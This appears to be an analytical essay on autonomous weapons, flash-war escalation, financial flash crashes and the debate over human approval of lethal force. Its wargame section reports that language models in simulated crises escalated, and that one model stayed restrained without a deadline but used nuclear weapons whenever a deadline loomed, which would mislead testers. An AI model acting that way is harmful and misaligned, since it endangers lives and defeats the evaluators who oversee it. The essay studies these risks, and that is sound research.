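The commanders who drew up target lists for Gaza and Iran could set their own pace largely because buildings, unlike an opposing force, don't react. If both sides automate their forces, each side's machines have to respond to the other's, and a commander may be unable to slow down without losing. There is no well-documented case of two armed forces starting a war by accident this way, so most of the evidence comes from financial markets, wargames and simulated crises.

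### The flash-war argument

Scharre uses the term "flash war" for a conflict in which two automated forces respond to each other faster than their leaders can learn what is happening, and a small error grows into fighting that nobody chose. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagine two swarms of armed drones close together during a political crisis. One side's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. The software has a fraction of a second to evade or counter-attack, and if it waits, its side may lose the swarm.

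The argument needs five premises:

- Both sides have weapons that can attack without approval, within reach of each other.
- A false signal or a malfunction sets one of them off.
- Each response provokes a bigger one, so the exchange grows instead of dying out.
- It grows faster than leaders can understand it and order a stop.
- Nothing else stops it, such as a limit in the software, a lack of ammunition or an outside authority.

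Accidental escalation results from events nobody intended, while in inadvertent escalation someone acts on purpose but doesn't mean to escalate (NDU Press, 2023). A flash war could begin with an accident and continue even if every weapon then responded exactly as its owners intended.

A little arithmetic shows when an exchange would grow. Suppose force A fires one shot by mistake. Force B fires b shots for every shot from A, and A fires a shots for every shot from B. After k full rounds, A's latest salvo is

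(ab)ᵏ shots.

If a and b are both 1.5, A's salvo grows to about 58 shots after five rounds, which take 20 seconds at two seconds per response. If A instead fires back an average of half a shot for each one it receives, ab is 0.75 and the exchange dies out after about ten shots in total. One side can therefore prevent runaway growth on its own, but only by firing fewer shots than it receives.

In 2011, two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other in a similar but harmless way. One program priced a biology textbook at about 0.998 times the other seller's price, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent, so about 52 rounds would take a $100 book to the $23.7 million that Altmann and Sauer report. Both programs worked as designed, and it took weeks for one of the sellers to notice and step in. Nobody had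 bought the book.

Leaders also need to understand a problem before they can stop it, which may take much longer than giving the order. Scharre illustrated this in CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control room had some 2,000 alarms, and operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve was stuck open. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such events "normal accidents", because some are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts affect each other quickly and in complicated ways. Scharre argues that the danger is greater in war because rivals don't show each other their software and so can't test how their systems would interact.

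### The Flash Crash

Share prices in New York were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. At 2:32 pm, an algorithm began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts for an investor. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

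Some of the contracts went to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. These programs tried to resell them, found few other buyers and began selling to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in about 15 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, roughly half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

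This mattered because the selling algorithm based its sales on trading volume. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but here much of it came from the same contracts being resold repeatedly. Under the 9 per cent rule, 27,000 trades would lead the algorithm to sell about 2,400 more contracts, although the fast traders' net purchases were only about 200.

The E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, according to the official report as quoted by Mother Jones (2010). At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically paused trading in it for five seconds, and slides from the SEC (2010), the main American market regulator, date the start of the rebound to that pause. The Dow Jones index of leading shares had fallen nearly 10 per cent, and some shares had briefly traded for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices,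 but a missile strike cannot be undone afterwards.

The crash supports part of the flash-war argument, because programs that followed their owners' instructions made each other's effects worse. But a person's decision to sell helped set it off, and there was a real shortage of buyers. In the 13 minutes before the pause, some long-term investors sold over 80,000 contracts net, while others bought only about 50,000.

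People also dispute the official account. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said his conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance of orders. CNAS calls this kind of manipulation "behavioral hacking". An enemy who knew how a force's software responds might trigger it deliberately, or a third party might do so to start a war between two others.

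### Crashes in under a second

The Flash Crash lasted minutes, long enough for people to take part. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) looked for much faster events in share prices from 2006 to 2011. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* was an early version of their 2013 paper on trading beyond human response time. They defined a crash as a price fall of more than 0.8 per cent in under 1.5 seconds, with at least ten downward ticks before an upward one, and a spike as the equivalent rise.

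They found 18,520 such events, roughly a dozen per trading day. Shorter events were more common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as 900 to 1,000 milliseconds.

The mix of event sizes also changed at durations of around one second. The sizes of longer events followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of size divides the number of larger events by the same factor. This pattern broke down when the researchers included spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds or crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds. People need around a second to notice a change and act on it, so Johnson and colleagues concluded that machines alone were setting prices on shorter timescales. They suggest that the limit is lower for crashes because most traders own shares and react faster to a fall.

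To explain why machines alone would cause more crashes, they used a model in which N traders choose strategies based on the last m price movements. There are 2^(m+1) distinct strategies, and what matters is the number of strategies per trader:

η = 2^(m+1)/N.

If η is above 1, few traders share a strategy, so their trades largely cancel out and the typical price swing grows roughly with √N. If η is below 1, many traders crowd into the same strategies and the swing grows with N. For example, if 1,000 traders remember ten price movements, there are 2,048 strategies, and the researchers' formula gives a typical swing of about 23 in the model's units. If they remember only three, there are 16 strategies and the swing is at least 144. Fast programs have little time to use past information, so they have fewer, simpler strategies.

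This explanation fits the data, but the data didn't identify the traders, so the absence of people is inferred from timing. In the model, traders cause a crash by crowding, or doing the same thing at once, whereas the opposing forces in a flash war would provoke each other. The closer military parallel is a whole fleet of drones making the same mistake because they run the same program.

More recent research points to a simpler cause. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) applied almost the same definition to 100 heavily traded American stocks and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 events occurred on 28 January, nearly all of them in American Airlines shares during a sudden rush to buy.

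On average, the gap between buyers' and sellers' best prices widened before an event began, and the largest price jumps tended to occur when there was little trading. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that many events probably happen because traders cancel their offers, briefly leaving few others in the market. For example, if the best bid for a share is $50, the next is $49.50, and the first bidder, whether a human or a program, cancels, the next sale takes place 1 per cent lower without any program having reacted to another.

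Henrichs and colleagues lacked full order records and don't rule out other mechanisms. But if they are right, most of the thousands of tiny crashes did not involve machines provoking each other, so the crashes are much weaker evidence for flash war than they first appear. The Flash Crash is a closer parallel, but it is only one case.

### Calling a halt

The five-second pause in 2010 gave people time to reconsider and programs time to reset. American regulators later added circuit breakers for individual stocks, which stop trading in a stock when its price moves too far too fast. These breakers limit sudden falls but don't prevent them. On one day in August 2015, they halted trading more than 1,000 times.

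The effect of slowing only part of a system is less clear. In 2016 an American exchange began routing orders through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delayed them by 350 microseconds and reduced the advantage of the fastest traders. Johnson (2017) warned in *To slow, or not to slow?* that nobody knew how the delay would affect the whole network of exchanges. A military that made some of its weapons wait for approval while others fired at once would face similar uncertainty.

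Trading halts work because an exchange can stop everyone at once, so nobody falls behind by stopping. Scharre said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that war has no good equivalent and no way to call a timeout. A government can order only its own weapons to stop, and it may not believe an enemy's promise to do the same afterwards.

Militaries can still limit their own forces, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law urges them to learn from what financial regulators did after 2010. For example, a swarm might have to stop after ten shots until a person renews its permission. In the earlier arithmetic, this limit lowers a, which can end the exchange even if the enemy changes nothing. But an enemy who discovers the limit can provoke ten shots and then attack.

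### Wargames and simulated leaders

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame in which the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, explored these problems in a conventional conflict. Players put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment, and the systems' speed then led to inadvertent escalation.

Autonomous weapons can serve as a threat because they make it harder to hold back. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, has imagined the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with autonomous American ships that fire on any Soviet ship that breaks the blockade. As the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (2026) recounts, this might deter Moscow, but only if Moscow believed the ships were autonomous. If Moscow thought the Americans were bluffing and sent its ships through,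 the weapons would fire even if nobody in Washington still wanted them to.

RAND calls its study exploratory. A single game can reveal a danger that planners had overlooked, such as players using autonomy settings as signals, but not how often that danger would arise. Someone also had to decide how the imaginary machines would behave, and real software might behave differently.

In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models each run eight fictional nations over 14 turns, and all five tended to escalate. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models and experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and were sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario. Both results are now historical, since far more capable models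 have replaced the ones tested.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew this was an accident. Twelve games had a deadline and nine did not. The table gives wins against other models. Its last row uses a scale on which nuclear weapons come into use at 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000.

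| Result | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, wins | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2, wins | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, wins | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2, median peak escalation | 175 | 900 |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and usually lost ground to opponents who noticed, but it used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. In one crisis it held back for 18 turns, then just before time ran out chose a large nuclear campaign, which the game's accident rule turned into all-out war. A tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have thought the model far safer than it was.

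If deadlines made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall in the deadline games only about 3 per cent of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the two effects. The deadlines limited the number of turns, but didn't give the models less time to think. They were more like an ultimatum that expires on Friday than the 20 seconds an officer might have to read a screen. The results suggest that a model may gamble when it is about to lose for good, which is worrying, but they provide little evidence about decision compression.

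No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. These results give little reason to hope that machines would calm a crisis. But the models may have treated the exercises as what they were, games with a winner and a loser in which no one would die.

### Leaders short of time

Researchers cannot randomly assign leaders more or less time to handle a nuclear crisis, so the evidence on real leaders comes from history. The political scientist Ole Holsti analysed the messages that European leaders wrote in the weeks before the First World War. As the crisis deepened, they wrote more about the lack of time and increasingly felt that they had few options while their enemies had many. This is dangerous because a leader who believes only the other side can still back down will wait for it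 to do so. But Holsti chose a crisis that ended in war, and leaders may feel just as rushed in crises that end peacefully.

In the Cuban missile crisis, by comparison, President John F. Kennedy took six days to choose a blockade after learning of the Soviet missiles. Several of his advisers favoured air strikes at first. He later said that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had needed to act within the first 24 hours. He was judging his own decision after it had turned out well, but the change in his advisers' views supports his claim.

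People also escalated without orders. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier that the United States would respond to such an attack by striking the missile site that fired, but Kennedy decided to wait. An automated system following that agreement would have struck the site, and another president might have too.

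The political scientist Alexander George saw a basic tension in crises between what makes a military operation effective and what leaders need to keep control of events. Burgess Laird applies this idea to autonomous weapons in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). He argues that getting inside an adversary's OODA loop is useful against a state like Iraq, but against a nuclear power it may leave no time to exchange signals or find a way out. An enemy that pauses its attacks may be offering to talk, but software written to exploit every opening could treat the pause as a chance to attack.

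### From a battle to a war

Most automatic weapons in service do not meet the first premise of the flash-war argument. Phalanx shoots at incoming missiles, and destroying a missile doesn't cause the enemy's computers to launch another. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that machine control was confined to a "very narrow domain" and that large-scale machine warfare was several decades away. It may come sooner, given how quickly AI has advanced. According to the Lowy Institute, both sides in Ukraine are now rapidly deploying drones and interceptors that use autonomous AI.

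Even defensive systems can provoke an attack. Shortly after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, another Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot fired and destroyed the radar, but nobody died. The exchange ended there, presumably because both sides were American and could sort it out by radio, which would have been harder for two enemies.

Physical limits would also restrict how far a flash war could spread. However quickly software chooses a target, weapons take time to reach it, and bombers need hours to fly to another continent. Ships and drones also run out of ammunition. The most likely result of a runaway exchange is therefore a battle among the forces already within range, after which leaders would have at least some time to decide what to do. They might hold fire, as Kennedy did, but perhaps hundreds of people would already be dead, and leaders would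 have little idea who had started the fighting.

Even if the machines do not escalate a conflict themselves, fear could lead people to do so. Laird imagines NATO drone swarms attacking Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to drive back an invasion. Russia might need some of the same radars and command posts for its nuclear forces, so Moscow could take the attack as the start of an attempt to disarm it. In a fictional history from NDU Press (2018), the United States and China slide into a limited nuclear exchange in under two hours, although leaders authorise it themselves and neither side uses fully autonomous weapons. The story isn't evidence that this would happen, but it illustrates how a war could move too fast for its leaders to understand even with a human in the loop.

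Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the effect of AI on nuclear stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, meaning forces that could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Submarines, for example, let a president wait to see whether a missile warning is real. They also give her less reason to act on the first confused reports of a battle between drones, although they would not protect the crews of ships within range of those drones.

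## Arguments and rules on whether a person must approve each use of force

Requiring a person to approve every attack can guard against machines on opposing sides provoking each other, but only if that person can catch mistakes in the time available without leaving their own side defenceless. Some writers would drop the requirement wherever approval is too slow. Others would keep it, at least in ground combat, or would have commanders do most of the judging before anyone launches a weapon.

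### When reviewers can't keep up

Two professors at the US Army War College, Hill and Gerras, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that human approval will break down from within. The title comes from an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that moves too fast. They hide the ones they miss in their mouths and clothes, so their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and has the belt sped up.

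Hill and Gerras expect something similar in a high-intensity war. Sensors and unmanned weapons will produce decisions faster than officers can make them, and the longer a decision waits, the older its information will be. Officers who can't slow the flow of decisions will find their own ways to keep up. They may bundle many small decisions into one approval, or accept whatever the software recommends. They may also change its settings without permission, for instance by marking urgent cases as routine, hiding details or letting the software handle more cases on its own. The records will still show that a person approved everything, so commanders may not notice that the officers have lost control.

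Bundling is riskier than it sounds. Suppose software proposes 20 targets, each with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that the list contains at least one mistake is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

An officer who approves such lists with one click will approve a mistaken attack nearly two-thirds of the time, perhaps without looking at its target.

Hill and Gerras also suggest that a machine designed to weigh risks to people might choose more humanely than a person using software built only to advise. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people judged job applicants as less human when they believed an algorithm had selected the applicants. Officers might see the people on a machine's target list this way too. But hiring is very different from choosing whom to bomb, and the finding concerns how people view those a machine selects, so it does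 not show how humane the machine's own choices would be.

The best reply is that all this is a reason to avoid overloading reviewers rather than to abandon review. Hill and Gerras offer a prediction without measuring how often officers cut corners. Their main wartime example is Lavender in Gaza, where commanders controlled how fast targets reached reviewers and could have slowed the pace or added people. Militaries could also lock the software's settings so that an officer needs a superior's agreement to hand it more decisions. But the reply is much weaker when the enemy sets the pace, as in a mass drone attack, and that is the kind of war Hill and Gerras have in mind. They accept that people working with AI will probably do well in some other settings.

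### If the other side drops the step

An officer who reviews every target well may still lose to an opponent who attacks without human review. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security website, explains the problem using the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but as long as a person decides, the cycle can't be faster than that person's decision.

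Officials have started to make the same case. A British official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine, which states that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

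How much the delay from human approval matters depends on how long the rest of the attack takes. Suppose each side's software needs one second per decision and human approval adds nine. In a duel between systems that act instantly, the side without approval gets ten moves for every one by its opponent. If the weapons then take five minutes to reach their targets, approval makes the whole attack only about 3 per cent longer. The argument that approval is too slow is therefore strong for close-range fights between drones and weak for most long-range strikes. It also relies on guesses about what opponents will do, and the Chinese military's newspaper continues to insist that human commanders have final authority.

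A different reply, published in War on the Rocks, is that restraint is itself a military advantage because it holds alliances together and keeps voters willing to support a war. In British targeting practice, a legal adviser assesses whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser assesses whether it would be wise. In the article's hypothetical example, an army could lawfully kill an enemy commander, but he is in secret talks about a ceasefire. Someone has to weigh killing him against ending the talks, without a common scale for comparing the two.

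That is a good reason to keep people in charge of strikes on commanders and buildings, but it doesn't apply to a crew with a swarm of drones ten seconds away, which has no time to consult a policy adviser. Even by the article's own account, present methods of review can't match the pace AI makes possible.

### Cyber defence

The case for removing approval is clearest in computer security. The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker's projections, which may prove wrong, put it below an hour by the end of 2026 and below a minute in 2028.

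Suppose a reviewer needs two hours to check a repair that software has written. When attackers took a month to break in, the check used less than 0.3 per cent of the available time, but if they take an hour, they are inside the network before she finishes. AI systems such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview can find and exploit unknown flaws with little or no human help, so attackers no longer need many skilled people to keep up this pace.

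Automatic defence is also easier to accept because defenders can undo many of its mistakes. If software wrongly cuts a laptop off from the network, someone can reconnect it an hour later. Other mistakes are harder to undo. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Defenders can reduce that risk by trying an automatic repair on a few machines first, and by keeping a person in charge of anything that could shut down a hospital or a missile warning centre. Striking back at the attacking computers is harder to accept, because the attacker may have hijacked them from a third party.

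None of this carries over easily to weapons. The Cipher Brief's article starts with cyber defence because a failure there compromises a network rather than destroying a building.

### A person at the point of force

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for keeping human decisions on the use of force, using one he got wrong as his example. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

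Ramos thinks software that compared the sensors and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting it make the decision. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use behaviour and social cues to tell which. He thinks software only matches patterns, and that more data will not give it judgement. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea, where the surroundings are simpler.

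His own story does not support this well, because a trained leader was present, with context, experience and every reason to be careful, and he still made the mistake. All his information agreed, but it may not have been independent, since men who have heard that the enemy is approaching are more likely to assume that any movement is the enemy. He had also been fighting for most of a day. Software would not have been tired, but the same reports could have misled it.

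His argument also doesn't fully support his claim that AI can't do this kind of work even in principle. Militaries could test the claim by giving soldiers and software the same footage of crowded streets and comparing their mistakes, though they would have to repeat the test as the software improved. The sky is also less simple than he suggests, since crews have shot down airliners by mistake.

His account does show how responsibility works when a person decides. He immediately told his commander that the decision had been his. He could explain what he had relied on, and others could learn from his explanation.

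Mercy is a better argument than accuracy for requiring a person to approve each use of force. Paul Scharre, a former Ranger, recalls in *Army of None* that a girl of about five or six once circled his sniper team's position in Afghanistan with some goats, apparently reporting it to the Taliban by radio. He believes the law of war would have allowed the team to shoot her, but none of them considered it. A weapon programmed only to follow the law might have fired. Programmers could add a rule to protect young children, but they would have to anticipate each such case. But soldiers also kill out of anger or revenge, which software does not feel, so a person's judgement can make an attack more or less humane than one that simply follows the rules.

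### What a reviewer can catch

A person may also stop an attack because something looks wrong. Checking a machine's work is often much faster than doing the search. An analyst can look at 101 flagged images in under an hour, when finding them herself would take days. The Cipher Brief's article therefore goes too far when it argues that there is little point in using the machine if a reviewer redoes its work, and little point in having the reviewer if she doesn't. The article does acknowledge that she can catch obvious errors, including some that no person would make. The dilemma is real when a proper check would mean going back through all the intercepts and images behind a target.

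Human review can become a formality even without AI or a deadline. To comply with Pentagon rules on foreign access, Microsoft had American "digital escorts" enter changes to government computer systems on behalf of engineers in China. The escorts often didn't understand the changes, so in practice they passed on whatever the engineers sent.

Reviewers also have a personal reason to agree with the machine. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who wrongly overrides the software takes the blame herself, but can blame the software if she accepts its bad advice. A commander who wants honest reviews would have to protect people who reject targets, including those who sometimes reject valid ones.

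Legal responsibility is harder to settle. If the reviewer had 20 seconds and no access to the evidence, punishing her alone would be unfair. The Cipher Brief's article concludes that more of the responsibility belongs to the developers, testers, commanders and officials who decided what the system could do. Hepworth and colleagues add that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a weapon, so responsibility never disappears. Even if this is true, responsibility can be divided among many people who each acted reasonably. If the engineer met the specification, the buyer followed the procedure and the commander relied on the tests, there may be nobody to hold at fault for the deaths.

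### Judging in advance

In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, the management professor Michael Santoro proposes moving most of the judgement to an earlier stage. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers who see one must decide whether it carries explosives or shopping. They will kill civilians if they attack too readily and let bombers through if they hold back too much. Santoro argues that governments and commanders should choose the balance between these errors beforehand, because a frightened soldier will not choose it consistently.

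The choice can be written as a threshold. Let p be the probability that the van is a threat, H the harm from destroying a harmless van and M the harm from missing a real threat. Attacking does less expected harm than waiting if (1 − p)H is smaller than pM, which means

p > H/(H + M).

If a government decides that killing the people in a harmless van is nine times as bad as missing a bomber, the threshold for firing is a 0.9 probability that the van carries a bomber. Software will apply that threshold the same way at the end of a long night as at the start.

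Critics object that war is too varied for such rules. Santoro replies that if a situation is too new for a system trained on large amounts of data, a single person under fire is unlikely to do better. He adds that if soldiers can recognise a suspicious van from reliable cues, engineers can in principle build those cues into the software.

This is persuasive when the person knows nothing that the system doesn't. But suppose one white van in three on a certain road belongs to attackers, and the software looks for a driving pattern that is 20 times as common among them. For a van that fits the pattern, the odds are

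(1/2) × 20 = 10 to 1,

or 91 per cent, so the weapon attacks. Then an aid agency brings in a fleet of white vans, and only one in 21 now belongs to attackers. The odds become

(1/20) × 20 = 1 to 1.

Software that still uses the old figure reports 91 per cent and attacks, and half of the vans it destroys are harmless. An operator who has heard about the aid agency, or who can read the name on the side of the van, would know that this figure is too high. Patriot's preset criteria for a hostile missile also contributed to the loss of the British Tornado in 2003, because they were broad enough to fit the aircraft.

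Commanders can't foresee every such change, but they can limit how long an old judgement remains in use. Suppose civilians enter an empty valley at random, on average once every four hours. The chance that at least one group arrives during a mission of t hours is

1 − exp(−t/4).

That is about 6 per cent for a 15-minute mission, 63 per cent for four hours and 86 per cent for eight. A commander who has just seen that the valley is empty can reasonably send a drone to attack launchers there for the next 15 minutes, but a judgement she made in the morning is very unreliable by the afternoon.

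The commander can also limit the area and the types of target, and set abort conditions, such as people on foot near the launcher. An abort condition helps only if the drone's sensors can detect it, so someone asleep under the launcher would not trigger one. If she set limits that were too loose given what she knew, an inquiry can hold her responsible in a way it can't hold someone who had two seconds to decide.

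Santoro would still have people monitor the system as a whole. If it normally attacks two vans a day and has attacked ten by noon, the operator should stop it. Such monitoring can only catch a pattern after several attacks, and people are bad at watching for rare failures.

### From meaningful human control to meaningful human command

Much of this debate uses the term meaningful human control, the disputed standard that people must have enough understanding, time and power to direct the use of force. The campaign group Article 36 was putting it to diplomats by 2013. There is still no agreed definition, but Hepworth and colleagues report four elements that most versions share:

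- The operator has the training and information to make an informed decision.
- She can step in, and has enough time to understand what is happening before she does.
- Engineers have tested the system well enough that it behaves predictably.
- Somebody is accountable for it from design to retirement.

None of these versions specifies how many seconds count as "enough time". The UN's group of experts now prefers the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is even vaguer.

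Amoroso and colleagues extend the standard to decision-support systems, which were less of a concern in the older debate and always leave the final decision to a person. They want people who receive a recommendation to be able to check whether the software's detections are accurate, assess its advice carefully, estimate the effects of acting on it, and reject it. In their view, the person must catch failures, answer for the result and act as a moral agent. Someone who approves a target without being able to check it can't catch failures, and arguably fills the other two roles only formally. Reviews of 20 seconds fail this standard, even though a human was in the loop each time.

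Hepworth and colleagues think the aim should be "meaningful human command" rather than control. Constant supervision needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and it loses the speed that made the machine attractive. Their proposal is modelled on mission command, in which an officer explains the purpose, limits and intended result of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. An autonomous system would work within the officer's intent in the same way.

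The paper's own table of principles shows a weakness in the comparison. Drawing on earlier work, it lists mutual trust as not applicable to machines, and shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative as only partly applicable. A lieutenant told to hold a bridge will see that the order no longer serves its purpose once the enemy has crossed elsewhere, and will call her commander or do something more useful. Her commander can delegate so much because she understands what the order was for. Newer AI systems may be better at this than those the table was based on, but an armed force would need to test that before relying on it.

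The philosopher Kate Devitt, who introduced the term, made a narrower proposal that avoids some of this difficulty. Her advance control directives are modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer speak. The commander would specify what the system may do in each of a range of situations. As with patients, a situation may arise that the document doesn't cover, and the safest default is then probably for the weapon not to attack.

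### The five-second minimum

Other proposals keep the existing approval step and try to protect the time for it. ARI proposes a minimum of five seconds before a lethal attack. Commanders could waive this minimum when operations require it, and could set longer ones where there are many civilians, the target is ambiguous or the act is hard to reverse.

The lower end of the figure comes from the studies of drivers taking over automated cars. For the upper end, ARI cites research on combat identification, the task of telling friend from enemy, in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification significantly worse. The problem there was old data, since a vehicle moving at 15 metres a second is 150 metres from where a ten-second-old display puts it. The research doesn't show that an officer does worse if she looks at a live display for longer, so it gives no real reason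 to stay below ten seconds.

ARI also cites the Tornado case and says the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds to decide, but the British inquiry put the time at about a minute. The case is therefore better evidence that even much more than five seconds can be too little time when the information is wrong.

Five seconds gives a person time to notice problems but rarely to investigate them. ARI describes a naval officer whose software reports, with 94 per cent confidence, that a fast attack boat is closing on an aircraft carrier. In five seconds she might see that the boat is inside a fishing harbour or heading away, but she could not find out whether the radio signal that made it look hostile really came from that boat. A veto based on what she notices is still worth having, and the delay matters very little, since a boat at 40 knots covers only about 100 metres in that time. A boat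 20 kilometres away would take 16 minutes to arrive, so she could spend several minutes deciding. A fixed five-second minimum may do harm in such cases if commanders start to treat it as the normal time for a decision.

The wording of the rule would also matter. If ten recommendations arrive together and their five-second timers run at the same time, the officer has an average of half a second for each. The rule would have to require five seconds of her attention for each recommendation. And if the weapon fires unless she objects, it would treat her as having consented even if she was distracted for those five seconds.

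### Better uses of time

More reviewers would help with planned strikes, where a modest team can check even a long target list. They would help much less against an incoming missile, because adding a second officer doesn't halve the time needed to understand a radar track.

Mandatory data checks take almost none of the officer's time. Software could reject a building as a target unless the file contains an image from, say, the past month and an analyst has confirmed what it shows. Such a rule would probably have stopped the strike on the school at Minab. The software should block the target rather than just display a warning, since hurried commanders can ignore warnings. Anyone who overrides the block should have to sign for it.

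The article in War on the Rocks goes further and suggests a second AI that challenges the first one's recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. The second AI could raise objections that a tired lawyer would miss. But if both systems use the same database, they may share its errors, and someone still needs time to read the objections. The article also warns of a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees.

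Amoroso and colleagues recommend designing systems to slow down at decisions with high stakes, and The Cipher Brief's article would separate acts that can be undone from those that can't. Another minute of review is worth taking if

qH > rL.

Here q is the chance that the minute reveals a mistake, H is the harm of that mistake, r is the chance that the target escapes or attacks in the meantime, and L is the loss if it does. Suppose a minute's check on a warehouse has a 1 in 100 chance of revealing a mistake that would kill 20 people, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the delay leads to five deaths. On average, waiting prevents 0.2 deaths and causes 0.005. If the target is instead a launcher with an even chance of firing within the minute and killing five people, waiting causes 2.5 deaths on average, and the officer should attack. Nobody will know these figures exactly, but in the warehouse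 case any one of them could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the answer.

### The rules in December 2026

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires these weapons to be designed so that people can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. New autonomous weapons generally need the agreement of three senior officials before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from that review if they target objects and not people, so the directive allows for cases where an attack limits the time to decide. The directive does not cover cyber operations.

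The directive's one clear provision on time applies to the weapon, which must finish its attack within the period and area that the commander and operator intended, or else stop or request the operator's input. The commander and operator therefore exercise a form of judgement in advance. The directive sets no minimum time for a person to think.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum calls for reliable, controllable AI and faster adoption, but it doesn't mention time for human review. A week after the memorandum was signed, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would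 limit the risks if a rapid revision shortened testing or reduced people's ability to exercise judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening definitions that people routinely confuse.

According to NDTV, the revised targeting doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which people start each action to ones in which AI starts it and people monitor. It also identifies serious moral and legal problems and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide any. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which can be consistent with the doctrine if the Pentagon was describing only current practice.

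Britain may be moving the same way. Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported in June that defence officials were considering ending the requirement that people always choose targets.

Most governments at the United Nations want binding rules on autonomous weapons. On 29 October a General Assembly committee approved a resolution on them by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Fakti's *UN begins debate on “killer robots”* reports that the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it and that China was among those that abstained. But the Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

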